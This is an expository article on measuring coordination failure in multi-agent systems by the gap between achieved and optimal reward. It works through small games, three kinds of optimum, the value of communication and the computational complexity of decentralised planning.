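# Measuring coordination failure in multi-agent systems by the gap between achieved and optimal reward

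## What the gap between achieved and optimal reward measures

A multi-agent system is a set of separate decision-makers, or agents, acting in a shared environment. Examples include robots in a warehouse, drones fighting a wildfire, and several copies of a language model working on one piece of software. Such a system can do badly even when every agent is competent, because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. One way to measure the loss is the coordination gap, which is the most reward the agents could have collected under perfect coordination minus the reward they did collect. That maximum is usually hard to determine.

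### Agents, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about its environment and chooses actions to influence it. The agent chooses using a policy, a function that takes what the agent has observed and returns an action or a probability for each action. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, on a scale set by the task's designer. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one complete run of the task.

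The textbook's running example is a grid on which three robots must collect items. Every robot and every item has a skill level, and robots standing next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. A high-level robot can collect low-level items alone. A high-level item needs two or three robots next to it at the same time, and a robot that goes there alone wastes the trip.

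A joint policy is the policies of all the agents taken together. Write π for a joint policy and Uᵢ(π) for the return that agent i can expect under it. The aggregate reward is then the sum over all n agents:

J(π) = U₁(π) + U₂(π) + … + Uₙ(π)

Albrecht and colleagues call the same sum "welfare". If J* is the largest value of J(π) that any permitted joint policy can reach, and J is what the agents actually achieve, then

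coordination gap = J* − J

share of the optimum = J / J*

A perfectly coordinated team has a gap of 0 and a share of 1. The gap is in units of reward (items collected, trees saved), while the share has no units and makes sense only when the optimum is positive. Both J and J* are expected values, so a finite number of episodes gives only an estimate of J.

Using the plain sum of rewards is a choice, and it ignores how rewards are distributed among agents. Albrecht and colleagues point out that returns of (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) to two agents all have a welfare of 6, though most people would not call them equally fair. Sometimes the quantity of interest is not a sum of the agents' own rewards. Parikh, Nigam and colleagues, in *Context-Aware Inefficiency of Self-Interested Agents in UAV Wildfire Fighting*, model firefighting drones that each favour a particular region, while the overall aim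 is to minimise the number of burnt trees everywhere. A gap computed against the wrong objective will still look plausible, and they warn that no general set of criteria guides the choice of such an objective.

### A game with two options

Two agents each choose A or B once, at the same time and without communicating. They share a reward of 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. The optimal reward is 10.

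If each agent chooses between A and B by flipping a fair coin, both choose A a quarter of the time, both choose B a quarter of the time, and they differ half the time. The pair earns ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 4 on average. The gap is 6 and the share of the optimum is 0.4. If the agents instead settle on always choosing B, they earn 6 every time, so the gap is 4 and the share is 0.6.

The second pair does better, but its problem is of another kind. Every mismatch costs 10 relative to the optimum, and every agreement on B costs 4, which makes it possible to split each gap by cause:

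| Joint policy | Achieved | Gap | Lost to mismatch | Lost to agreeing on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both flip a coin | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Both always choose B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One always chooses A, the other chooses A six times in ten | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same gap for different reasons. In one pair, the agents always match but on the worse option. In the other, one agent always makes the right choice and its partner often doesn't. The gap alone doesn't distinguish these failures, which need different remedies.

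The two pairs also differ in how hard their loss is to escape, and the smaller gap may well be harder to close. If one of the coin-flippers switches to always choosing A, the pair's expected reward rises from 4 to 5, and the other agent then gains by doing the same. If one agent in the pair settled on B switches to A, the reward falls from 6 to 0. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, and so is both choosing A. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) uses a game with the same structure to show that two agents in a fully cooperative game can each respond sensibly to the other and still miss the best outcome.

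Tyran, in the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*, reserves "coordination failure" for agents who end up in the worse equilibrium and uses "miscoordination" for agents who reach no equilibrium. The coordination gap covers both, as well as losses that Tyran would put under neither heading. In the entry's example, a safe option gives an agent 1 whatever the partner does, and a riskier option gives each agent 2 if both take it and 0 otherwise. Two agents who both play safe collect a total of 2 out of a possible 4. Tyran then changes the game so that an agent who plays safe against a risk-taking partner gets 3. This makes it a prisoner's dilemma, in which playing safe is better for each agent regardless of what the other does, but two agents who both play safe still collect 2 out of a possible 4.

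The gap is 2 in both games. In the original version, the agents fail because neither is sure of the other, and a little mutual confidence would fix this. In the dilemma, confidence wouldn't help, because playing safe earns an agent exactly 1 more than taking the risk, whatever its partner does. Tyran calls this second case a cooperation problem. It seems best to read the coordination gap as the reward the group lost by failing to act together, regardless of why it failed.

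Regret is easy to confuse with the gap. Under the standard definition that Albrecht and colleagues give, an agent's regret is the difference between what it could have earned with the best single action and what it did earn, *holding the other agents' actions fixed*. If the pair that always chooses B plays ten rounds, neither agent has any regret, because choosing A against a partner who chose B would have earned nothing. Yet the pair has collected only 60 out of a possible 100. Individual regret doesn't measure a loss that the agents could recover only by changing their actions together. Some papers define regret differently. In *DICE* (2026), a paper on coordination among language-model agents, "regret" means the shortfall in total welfare against a reference joint policy, added up over rounds of learning, which is a coordination gap.

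### Where the measure comes from

The idea has two parents, one in the economics of organisations and one in computer science.

Marschak (1955), *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, begins a scientific analysis of organisations with the team, which Marschak considered a particularly simple form. Members of a team want the same thing, but each controls different decisions and may know different facts. In Arrow (1982), *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, each agent receives some information about a situation that nobody fully knows, then decides using only that information. The team problem is to choose all the agents' decision rules jointly and in advance, to make the expected outcome as good as possible. In current terms, this is the search for an optimal joint policy. According to Arrow, Marschak's purpose was to bring the cost of information into the theory of resource allocation.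 Much of the older theory sought to reach the full optimum with as little communication as possible, whereas team theory fixes the amount of communication and studies how well a group can do within it.

The other line starts from agents who want different things. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) considered selfish users of a shared network and proposed measuring how well the system works by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. They called this the coordination ratio, but in the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) they used "price of anarchy" because the original name had faded from the literature. They said they were interested in "the cost of the lack of coordination", as distinct from the losses due to not knowing the future and to limited computing power, which computer scientists already knew how to measure.

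The price of anarchy is a property of a game, and describes the worst stable outcome that any self-interested agents could reach. The coordination gap suits experiments better because it describes what particular agents did, whether or not their behaviour was stable.

Both lines continue in current work on language models. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its measure explicitly from Marschak. It compares the score of one model that sees a whole problem with the score of two copies that each see part of it and have to talk to each other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows the game-theoretic line and places pairs of identical models on a scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome. The models choose once, without communicating, much as in the A/B game.

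### Three difficulties

The A/B game has only four outcomes, their payoffs are known, and the agents presumably understand the rules. Real measurements lack these advantages.

**The gap depends on which optimum is used.** In a variant of the game, a coin toss decides which option pays 10 and which pays 6, and only one agent sees the result. A planner who sees the coin and controls both agents earns 10 every time. Two agents who cannot communicate do best by agreeing beforehand on one option and sticking to it, which earns 8 on average. (If the informed agent follows the coin instead, the two will mismatch half the time.) A pair that earns 8 therefore has a gap of 2 relative to the planner's optimum, but no gap relative to the best that agents can do without communicating. Arrow notes that, in general, full information allows a higher expected payoff, but that information also has costs to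 set against the gain. Either optimum is valid, but a gap can't be interpreted unless the researcher says which one it uses. Otherwise, a team may look incompetent when it only lacked information.

The optimal reward is often hard to compute. Checking four outcomes is easy, but the three robots on the grid have six actions each, which makes 216 joint actions at every step and more than 10²³ possible sequences over ten steps. Some methods avoid trying every sequence, but they have limits. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes both an easy case and a hard one. Radner showed that some team problems with normally distributed uncertainty and quadratic costs have linear optimal policies, whereas Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general case is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Even in the simple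 network that Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied, where users spread their traffic over identical parallel links, computing the optimum is NP-complete. They bounded the optimum instead, using the fact that the busiest link must carry at least the largest single load and at least the average load per link. A bound was enough for their purpose, and it is often the most that someone measuring a gap can get.

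The gap between achieved and optimal reward does not distinguish miscoordination from incompetence, and in harder tasks both contribute to it. Two agents who guess at random because they cannot read the payoff table will earn 4 in the A/B game, the same as two agents who understand the table perfectly but flip coins. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that teams of language models collected about 6% of the attainable reward at every level of difficulty. The missing 94% should not be attributed to coordination alone, because some of the tasks also require spatial reasoning, at which language models have shown weaknesses even when working alone. Sun and colleagues use only tasks that a single agent with all the information can solve at a high rate, so any reward the pair loses is more plausibly due to working as a pair.

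Chance may also explain an apparent coordination effect. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) tested two ways of helping agents coordinate and found no detectable effect. It then compared set-ups whose inputs to the model were equivalent at the start, so any difference between them had to be noise. Across two random seeds, the differences ranged from −3 to +18 percentage points. On that benchmark, an apparent coordination effect of ten points from a single run could therefore be entirely noise.

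## Choosing what counts as perfect coordination

A researcher can measure a team against at least three optima, which differ in how much the ideal decision-maker knows.

### Three optima in order

From highest to lowest, they are:

- The **full-state optimum** is the highest aggregate reward open to one planner who sees the true state of the environment and controls every agent.
- The **central optimum** is the highest aggregate reward open to one planner who has all agents' information and controls all their actions. This planner knows whatever any agent has observed, and nothing more.
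- The **decentralised optimum** is the highest aggregate reward open to agents who each act on their own information and the messages that the rules allow.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots on a grid that try to meet as soon as possible. Each robot sees its own position but not the other's, and its moves sometimes fail. A planner who knows both positions can redirect one robot when the other gets stuck. Without that knowledge, the robots may have to agree on a meeting place in advance and head for it. If hidden terrain also affects their movement, a planner who could see it might do better still.

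The ordering holds because a planner can ignore what it knows. A planner with both robots' information can earn at least as much as the robots acting separately, since it can order each robot to do what it would have done anyway. Likewise, a planner that sees the true state can do at least as well as one that has only the robots' observations. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, proved this ordering for tasks that unfold over many steps. They also placed a case between the central and the decentralised optimum, in which agents share all their observations one step late. Shortening the delay never lowers the optimum.

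Measured scores need not follow the same order as the optima. Sun and colleagues proved that a pair of agents cannot beat the best policy available to a planner with the pair's combined information. Yet in a few of their experiments, two language models that each saw part of a problem outscored one model that saw all of it. This was possible because the single model's score was below the optimum.

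The ordering makes it possible to split a team's total shortfall into three parts, none of them negative:

full-state optimum − achieved reward =

(full-state optimum − central optimum), the loss from missing information

\+ (central optimum − decentralised optimum), the loss from missing communication

\+ (decentralised optimum − achieved reward), the loss from poor play

A team loses reward to missing information when no agent observed something that mattered, and better sensors would fix this. It loses reward to missing communication when one agent's knowledge did not reach another. This second loss is also the *value of communication*, since it equals what a perfect team would gain from complete and free sharing. The remaining loss comes from poor play, and the agents could have avoided it with the information and channels they had.

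Some of these terms can be zero. If the state consists only of the robots' positions, the two robots together know the full state, so the full-state and central optima are equal. Goldman and Zilberstein call such a problem jointly fully observable.

### The two-bit game

A very small game is enough to separate the central from the decentralised optimum. Each of two agents sees a private random bit, x1 or x2, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Agent 1 then chooses a bit a1 and agent 2 chooses a bit a2, without communicating. They share a reward of 1 if

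a1 XOR a2 = x1 AND x2

and get nothing otherwise. XOR is 1 when two bits differ, and AND is 1 when both are 1. The agents therefore need to give different answers if both private bits are 1, and the same answer in the other three cases. Physicists know this as the CHSH game, and Ambainis (2026), in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*, describes it as the best-known example of a game that separates classical from quantum correlations.

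The central optimum is 1, because a planner who sees both bits wins every time by choosing actions 0 and 1 when both bits are 1, and actions 0 and 0 otherwise. The full-state optimum is also 1, because the two private bits are the whole state.

To find the decentralised optimum, consider first agents who do not randomise. Each agent has four possible rules: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy its private bit, or reverse it. That makes 16 joint policies, and it is easy to count how many of the four equally likely pairs of private bits each one wins:

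| Agent 1's rule | Agent 2: always 0 | Agent 2: always 1 | Agent 2: copy | Agent 2: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Copy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No joint policy wins all four, so the best the agents can do is win three times out of four. There is also a short proof that does not need the table, which appears in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025). Write a1(0) for agent 1's answer when its private bit is 0, and so on. To win whenever at least one private bit is 0, the agents must satisfy

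a1(0) = a2(0), a1(0) = a2(1) and a1(1) = a2(0).

Together these give a1(1) = a2(0) = a1(0) = a2(1), so the agents also give the same answer when both private bits are 1, the one case where they need to differ. Any joint policy that wins the other three cases must therefore lose this one.

With one bit of communication, the team can always win. Agent 1 sends x1 to agent 2 and chooses 0. Agent 2 then knows both private bits and chooses x1 AND x2. This raises the decentralised optimum from 3/4 to 1, so the value of communication in this game is 1/4. A second message, from agent 2 back to agent 1, would not raise the optimum further.

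A team that scores 0.70 without communicating is 0.30 short of the central optimum and 0.05 short of the decentralised one. The agents could not have avoided 0.25 of the 0.30 shortfall, and only the other 0.05 is due to poor play. The team would score exactly 0.70 if both agents had agreed always to choose 0 but one of them chose 1 by mistake one time in ten. Its score is 70% of the central optimum and 93% of the decentralised one.

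A gap of 0.05 takes many rounds to detect. Over 100 rounds, the score of a team that plays perfectly has a standard error of about 0.043, so a result of 0.70 would be unremarkable. Over 1,000 rounds, the standard error is about 0.014. The bound also helps check the experiment, because a team that reliably scores above 3/4 probably has a channel that the researcher did not count, such as a shared file.

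The decentralised optimum assumes that the agents agreed on their joint policy beforehand. Goldman and Zilberstein also assume this, as their agents plan together with no limits on sharing and then act separately. In the two-bit game, eight of the 16 joint policies are optimal, and every rule belongs to two of them. Two agents who each pick a rule at random, with no prior agreement, win only half the time, which is no better than guessing. The decentralised gap counts this loss as poor play, even if the agents never had a chance to agree.

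The optimum also depends on how the task assigns reward. If a team plays many rounds and earns 1 for each win, the best average per round stays at 3/4. If it instead receives the private bits for two rounds at once and earns a reward only if it wins both, Ambainis reports that the optimum is 10/16. This is higher than the 9/16 obtained by squaring 3/4, because each agent can make its answer in one round depend on its bit in the other. A researcher who used 9/16 would set the standard too low, and a good team would appear to beat it.

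### A case where all three optima differ

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which, unlike in the two-bit game, the agents lack information. Two rescuers are looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the right door 80% of the time, and must then enter a door without talking to the other. They get a joint reward of 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty p if they split up.

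| | p = −20 | p = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-state optimum | 10 | 10 |
| Central optimum | 6 | 6 |
| Decentralised optimum | 0 | 5.36 |
| Both rescuers follow their own signals | −0.4 | 5.36 |

A planner who knows where the victim is earns 10. A planner with only the two signals sends both rescuers to the same door. Both signals are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. In the remaining 32% they disagree, so the planner guesses and gains nothing on average. The expected reward is 10 × 0.64 − 10 × 0.04 = 6.

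Rescuers who each follow their own signal choose the same door when the signals agree and different doors when they disagree. They earn 6 + 0.32p on average, where p is the penalty for splitting up. With a penalty of −2 they earn 5.36, which is the best they can do. With a penalty of −20 they earn −0.4, and they would do better to ignore their signals and enter a door agreed on in advance, which earns 0 on average. The signals are equally accurate in both versions. Garrido-Merchán concludes that whether private information is worth using depends on the penalty for miscoordination, and advises anyone reading a benchmark result to check that penalty before asking whether the agents learned to use their observations.

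With the penalty at −20, the choice of standard can change whether a team appears to coordinate badly or perfectly. Rescuers who always enter the agreed door score 6 below the central optimum and appear to waste useful information, but they match the decentralised optimum. Rescuers who follow their signals instead score 10.4 below the full-state optimum. Missing information accounts for 4 of that gap, missing communication for 6, and poor play for only 0.4.

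One message would recover the whole 6. If the first rescuer reports its signal and both enter the door it indicates, they are right 80% of the time and earn 10 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = 6, as much as the planner who sees both signals. When the penalty is −2, the same message adds only 0.64.

### Why shared randomness does not help

The table for the two-bit game covers only agents who never randomise. Letting them flip coins does not raise the optimum, even if both see the same coin. Once the coins have landed, each agent is following one of its four fixed rules, so a randomised joint policy is a mixture of the 16 deterministic ones. Its expected reward is a weighted average of theirs, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Oliehoek and colleagues prove the general result: in any task with a shared reward and a finite number of steps, states, actions and observations, at least one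 optimal joint policy is deterministic. (Quantum entanglement is not a mixture of this kind, and Ambainis gives the best winning rate with it as about 0.854.)

Shared randomness can still help a team that is playing below the optimum. In the A/B game of the previous section, two agents who each flip their own coin earn 4 on average. If both follow the same coin, they never mismatch and earn 8 on average. The optimum remains 10, which they reach by always choosing A.

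A shared coin can also spread the losses more evenly. A fixed policy that wins three cases out of four in the two-bit game always loses the same case. For each of the four cases, the table contains an optimal policy that loses only that case. A team that uses a shared coin to choose evenly among four such policies wins 3/4 of the time whatever the private bits are. This would matter if an opponent chose the bits, but it doesn't change the average when the bits are random.

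If a signal that both agents see carries information about the task, the researcher should treat it as an observation and include it in the information that defines the decentralised optimum. Goldman and Zilberstein describe robots that meet in one place when the sun shines and in another when it doesn't. The weather is an observation if rain floods one of the meeting places, but if it has no bearing on the reward, it only gives the robots a shared source of randomness, like a coin flip they both see.

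### When messages have a cost

So far, agents could either send messages freely or not at all. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) cover the cases in between by subtracting a penalty for each message from the team's reward. They prove that if messages carry no penalty, are instant and reliable, and can describe everything an agent observes, then no communication policy beats sharing every observation. The team's problem is then the same as that of a single planner with all the observations, so the decentralised optimum equals the centralised one. If the penalty is prohibitive, the team effectively has no channel.

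Teams of language models can often talk at length. Sun and colleagues let their pairs exchange up to 50 messages and did not penalize them for it in the score. If that is enough to share everything relevant, further communication has no value, and the central optimum is a fair benchmark for the pair. It would not be fair if the agents had a tight message limit, or if the score penalized time or computing.

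In the two-bit game, suppose each message reduces the team's reward by c. Agent 1 can send a message only when x1 is 1, and agent 2 can take silence to mean 0. The team then always wins and sends a message half the time, so it earns 1 − c/2 on average. A team that never communicates earns at most 3/4. The decentralised optimum is the larger of these two amounts, and messages are worth sending as long as c is below 1/2. When c is 0.2, the optimum is 0.9, so a team that earns 0.75 without communicating has a gap of 0.15. The same team would have no gap if there were no channel.

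Pynadath and Tambe tested communication rules in a simulation with two helicopters. An escort destroys an enemy radar at an unknown point on the route. A transport has to fly low and slowly until it knows that the radar is gone, which it may see for itself or learn from the escort. The researchers varied the reward penalty for sending a message and the chance that the transport sees the event. They measured each rule's loss against a policy that weighs the penalty against the benefit of reporting at the moment the radar is destroyed. An escort that always reported lost 0.161 on average, and one that never reported lost 0.160. Always reporting did worst when the penalty was high and the transport was likely to see the event anyway, and never reporting did worst in the opposite conditions.

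The policy they used as the standard was not quite optimal, because an exhaustive search found a better one for cases where the transport was likely to notice the event. In the better policy, the escort waits one step, infers from the transport's change of position whether it is still flying low, and reports only if it is. This improved the reward by only 0.011 on average over all conditions, but by up to 0.120 in some. The escort learned from the transport's movement without a message being sent, which Goldman and Zilberstein call indirect communication. Anyone who computes an optimum "without communication" therefore has to decide whether agents can observe the effects of each other's actions. If they can, the optimum may be higher than one would expect from the list of permitted messages.

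### Which optimum to use

**The central optimum is the benchmark to use when deciding whether to centralise a system or add channels.** The gap between it and the achieved reward is the most that a single planner with the same information could add, which is 0.30 for the two-bit team that scores 0.70. A new channel is worth at most 0.25, minus any penalty for sending messages, to a team that already plays optimally without one. It may be worth less to real agents, which can misuse it, or slightly more if it also helps them avoid mistakes.

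The decentralised optimum, computed with the information and channels the agents actually had, is the right benchmark for judging them. A large gap between this optimum and the achieved reward is a reason to improve the agents or the way they agree on a joint policy. If this gap is small and the value of communication is large, better agents will not help much. The full-state optimum is useful mainly for deciding whether to buy better sensors, because the gap to it includes reward the team lost by lacking facts that no agent could have known.

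A planner's optimum is a poor guide to how separate agents should act, even where it is the right benchmark for them. Oliehoek and colleagues show this with a standard test problem in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At each step an agent can open a door or listen, and listening indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. A planner who sees the state never needs to listen. When the researchers chose the agents' actions as if the state would become visible at the next step, the agents opened a door after hearing the tiger on the same side twice, and earned 3.19 on average over four steps. Under the optimal joint policy, they wait for a third matching sound and earn 4.80.

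The decentralised optimum is usually harder to compute than the central one, so a researcher may have only the central optimum. The gap between the agents' reward and the central optimum is then an upper limit on the loss from poor play, and it overstates that loss by exactly the value of communication. In the rescuers' problem, this gap overstates the loss by 0.64 or 6, depending on a penalty unrelated to the rescuers' skill.

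## Computing the optimum, or bounding it

For some tasks, a computer can find the exact optimal reward almost instantly. When teammates act over many steps and each has different information, this is often impossible in practice, and researchers must instead compute a range that contains the optimum.

### Tasks with an easy optimum

If a game has few joint policies, a researcher can find the optimum by scoring them all, as with the 16 joint policies of the two-bit game. This requires no insight into the task and guarantees the correct answer.

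Assignment problems are also easy, even when they are large. Suppose three robots must collect one item each, and the reward depends on which robot takes which item:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Robot 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Robot 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

If the robots choose in turn and each takes the best item left, they earn 9 + 4 + 3 = 16. The optimum is 19, which they reach if robot 1 takes item 2 and leaves item 1 to robot 2, so the gap is 3. An optimum can be quick to compute even when there are a huge number of possibilities. Three robots have six possible assignments, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The standard Hungarian algorithm still finds the best one quickly, because its running time grows with about the cube of the number of robots.

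Integer programming often suits scheduling problems. The researcher represents each yes-or-no decision, such as whether robot 2 starts job 5 at noon, by a variable that is 0 or 1. Linear inequalities express the limits, for example that no robot does two jobs at once. A solver searches for the values that give the highest reward within those limits. The search can take exponential time, but solvers handle many practical problems well.

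Most solvers also work with a relaxed problem, in which the variables can be fractions. Suppose two robots have four hours each, and there are three jobs that each take three hours and earn 10. If the robots could earn credit for fractions of jobs, they would complete 8/3 jobs and earn 26.7. No real schedule can earn more than this, and every real schedule earns a multiple of 10, so none can earn more than 20. The robots can earn 20 by doing one job each, so 20 is the optimum. A solver that runs out of time can still report the best schedule it has found and the lowest upper bound it has proved.

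In these examples, all the relevant facts are available in advance. The robots can agree on the best plan before they start, so the central and decentralised optima are equal. Cases where agents learn different things as they go are harder.

### Planning for agents with separate information

The standard model for these cases is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, build it from two single-agent models. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state and must rely on observations that may be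 noisy or incomplete.

A Dec-POMDP has several agents, each with its own actions and observations. To specify one, a researcher has to supply:

- the number of agents, n;
- a finite set of states, and the probability that the task starts in each;
- a finite set of actions for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions;
- a finite set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of observations;
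- the team's reward for each state and combination of actions;
- the horizon h, which is the number of steps.

The optimal reward in a Dec-POMDP is a decentralised optimum because the agents plan together with full knowledge of the model but then act separately.

An agent's policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have received. With |O| possible observations per step, the number of these sequences over h steps is

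1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(h−1) = (|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1)

If the agent has |A| actions, it can choose any of them for each sequence. A team of n such agents therefore has

(|A|^((|O|^h − 1)/(|O| − 1)))^n

deterministic joint policies. It is enough to count deterministic ones, because at least one of them is optimal. The table shows how fast the number grows for two agents with two actions and two observations each.

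| Horizon | Observation sequences per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.07 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that scored a million joint policies per second would finish horizon 4 in about 18 minutes and horizon 5 in about 146,000 years. The number of joint policies grows *doubly exponentially* because the horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* that extra states only increase the time needed to score each joint policy, which grows in proportion to the number of states.

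### Why there is no general shortcut

The twenty-robot assignment problem also had an enormous number of possibilities, but a fast algorithm could solve it without checking them all. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no comparably fast algorithm works for Dec-POMDPs in general. They asked whether, given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon and a number K, there is a joint policy that earns at least K on average. This problem is NEXP-complete when there are two or more agents and the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

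NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Therefore, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This has been proved, whereas the similar belief about NP-complete problems rests on an unproved conjecture. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time.

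The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a square grid of a given size, with a particular type in the top-left corner and only certain types allowed next to each other. This problem was already known to be NEXP-complete.

In the game, the environment picks two squares of the grid at random and tells each agent about one of them. Each agent then names a tile type for its own square, without knowing its partner's. The team loses 1 if the two answers could not belong to the same valid tiling, and otherwise it gets 0. There are four checks:

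- agents with the same square must name the same tile;
- the tile for the top-left corner must be of the right type;
- tiles for horizontal neighbours must be compatible;
- tiles for vertical neighbours must be compatible.

An agent doesn't know its partner's square, so its answer for each square must fit whatever the partner says. Its policy is therefore in effect a tiling of the whole grid, and the team can be certain of getting 0 only if a valid tiling exists. This means that any method for computing the optimal reward could also solve the puzzle.

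The game is small even when the grid is huge. For a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, the environment can reveal the two positions one bit at a time in 40 steps, and it only needs to store a short running record of how they are related to run the checks. Yet each agent's policy has to cover all 1,048,576 squares. The difficulty comes from splitting the information between the agents. A planner that saw both positions would have a much easier task, because it could choose any two tiles that pass the checks for that pair and would never need a complete tiling.

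On this grid, the best joint policy might fail for only one pair of squares out of about a trillion, a loss too small to matter to anyone measuring a team. In general, though, an approximate optimum is no easier to compute than an exact one. Oliehoek and colleagues cite a proof by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein that finding a joint policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is NEXP-complete too. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method that avoids doubly exponential time can therefore guarantee a bound on its error.

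This rules out a fast method with a guarantee, known in advance, that holds for every problem. On a particular problem, one method may still find a good joint policy while another proves that no joint policy is much better. Many problems are also far easier than the worst case.

### Classes of problem that are easier

Goldman and Zilberstein identified several conditions that reduce the difficulty. In one version of their meeting problem, each robot's movements and observations depend only on its own position and actions, and the two positions together make up the whole state. Each robot can then act optimally using only its current position and the time step. On a grid of 25 squares with ten steps, its policy needs 250 entries, compared with about 4 trillion for a policy that covers every sequence of observations. Problems of this kind are NP-complete, so they can still be hard, but so are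 many of the scheduling problems that integer programming handles routinely.

If the robots also have a single fixed meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, the problem becomes easy. Each robot takes its quickest route there, and a computer can work out each route separately. If there are several possible meeting places, the computer can find the best pair of routes to each and choose among them, as long as neither robot would ever gain by changing its destination on the way. Without the independence conditions, the problem is still NEXP-complete even when the robots share a goal.

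The optimum is also much easier to compute when agents share every observation immediately and without penalty, because they then face the same problem as a single planner.

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One planner who sees the state (MDP) | P-complete |
| One planner with partial observations (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate observations (Dec-POMDP) | NEXP-complete |
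| Agents with independent movements and observations who jointly see the whole state | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and equal costs for all actions | P-complete |
| Agents who share all observations freely | The same as for one planner |

P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, but PSPACE-complete problems probably can't, and the known exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. Free sharing therefore removes the added difficulty of decentralisation but not the difficulty of partial observability, unless the pooled observations reveal the state. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) notes that exact planning for one agent is PSPACE-hard even when its observations contain no randomness.

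Goldman and Zilberstein point out that if sending messages reduces the agents' reward, computing the optimum is, in the worst case, as hard as it is when the agents cannot communicate.

### An exact optimum for the tiger problem

The tiger problem from the previous section has published exact values. The team's reward at each step depends on both agents' actions:

- 20 if both open the treasure door, and 9 if one opens it while the other listens;
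- −2 if both listen;
- −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −101 if one opens it while the other listens;
- −100 if they open different doors.

After an agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are again placed behind the doors at random. The agents cannot communicate, and listening is accurate 85% of the time.

With three steps, the best plan is for both agents to listen twice. An agent that has heard the tiger on the same side both times then opens the other door, and one that has heard it on both sides listens again. Each agent is right twice with probability 0.7225, wrong twice with probability 0.0225, and has mixed evidence with probability 0.255. This gives the following outcomes at the third step:

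| Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.522 | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 0.368 | 9 |
| Both listen | 0.065 | −2 |
| They open different doors | 0.033 | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.011 | −101 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 |

The average reward at this step is 9.19. Subtracting 4 for the two rounds of listening leaves 5.19.

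This calculation gives the value of one plan, but showing that no other plan does better requires a search. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA*, developed multi-agent A-star, an exact method that builds joint policies one step at a time and avoids scoring every one. For each unfinished policy, it adds the exact reward for the steps already fixed to an optimistic estimate for the rest, such as what a planner who saw the state could earn. If the total is no higher than the score of some complete policy, the method can discard the unfinished policy and all its continuations, because none can do better.

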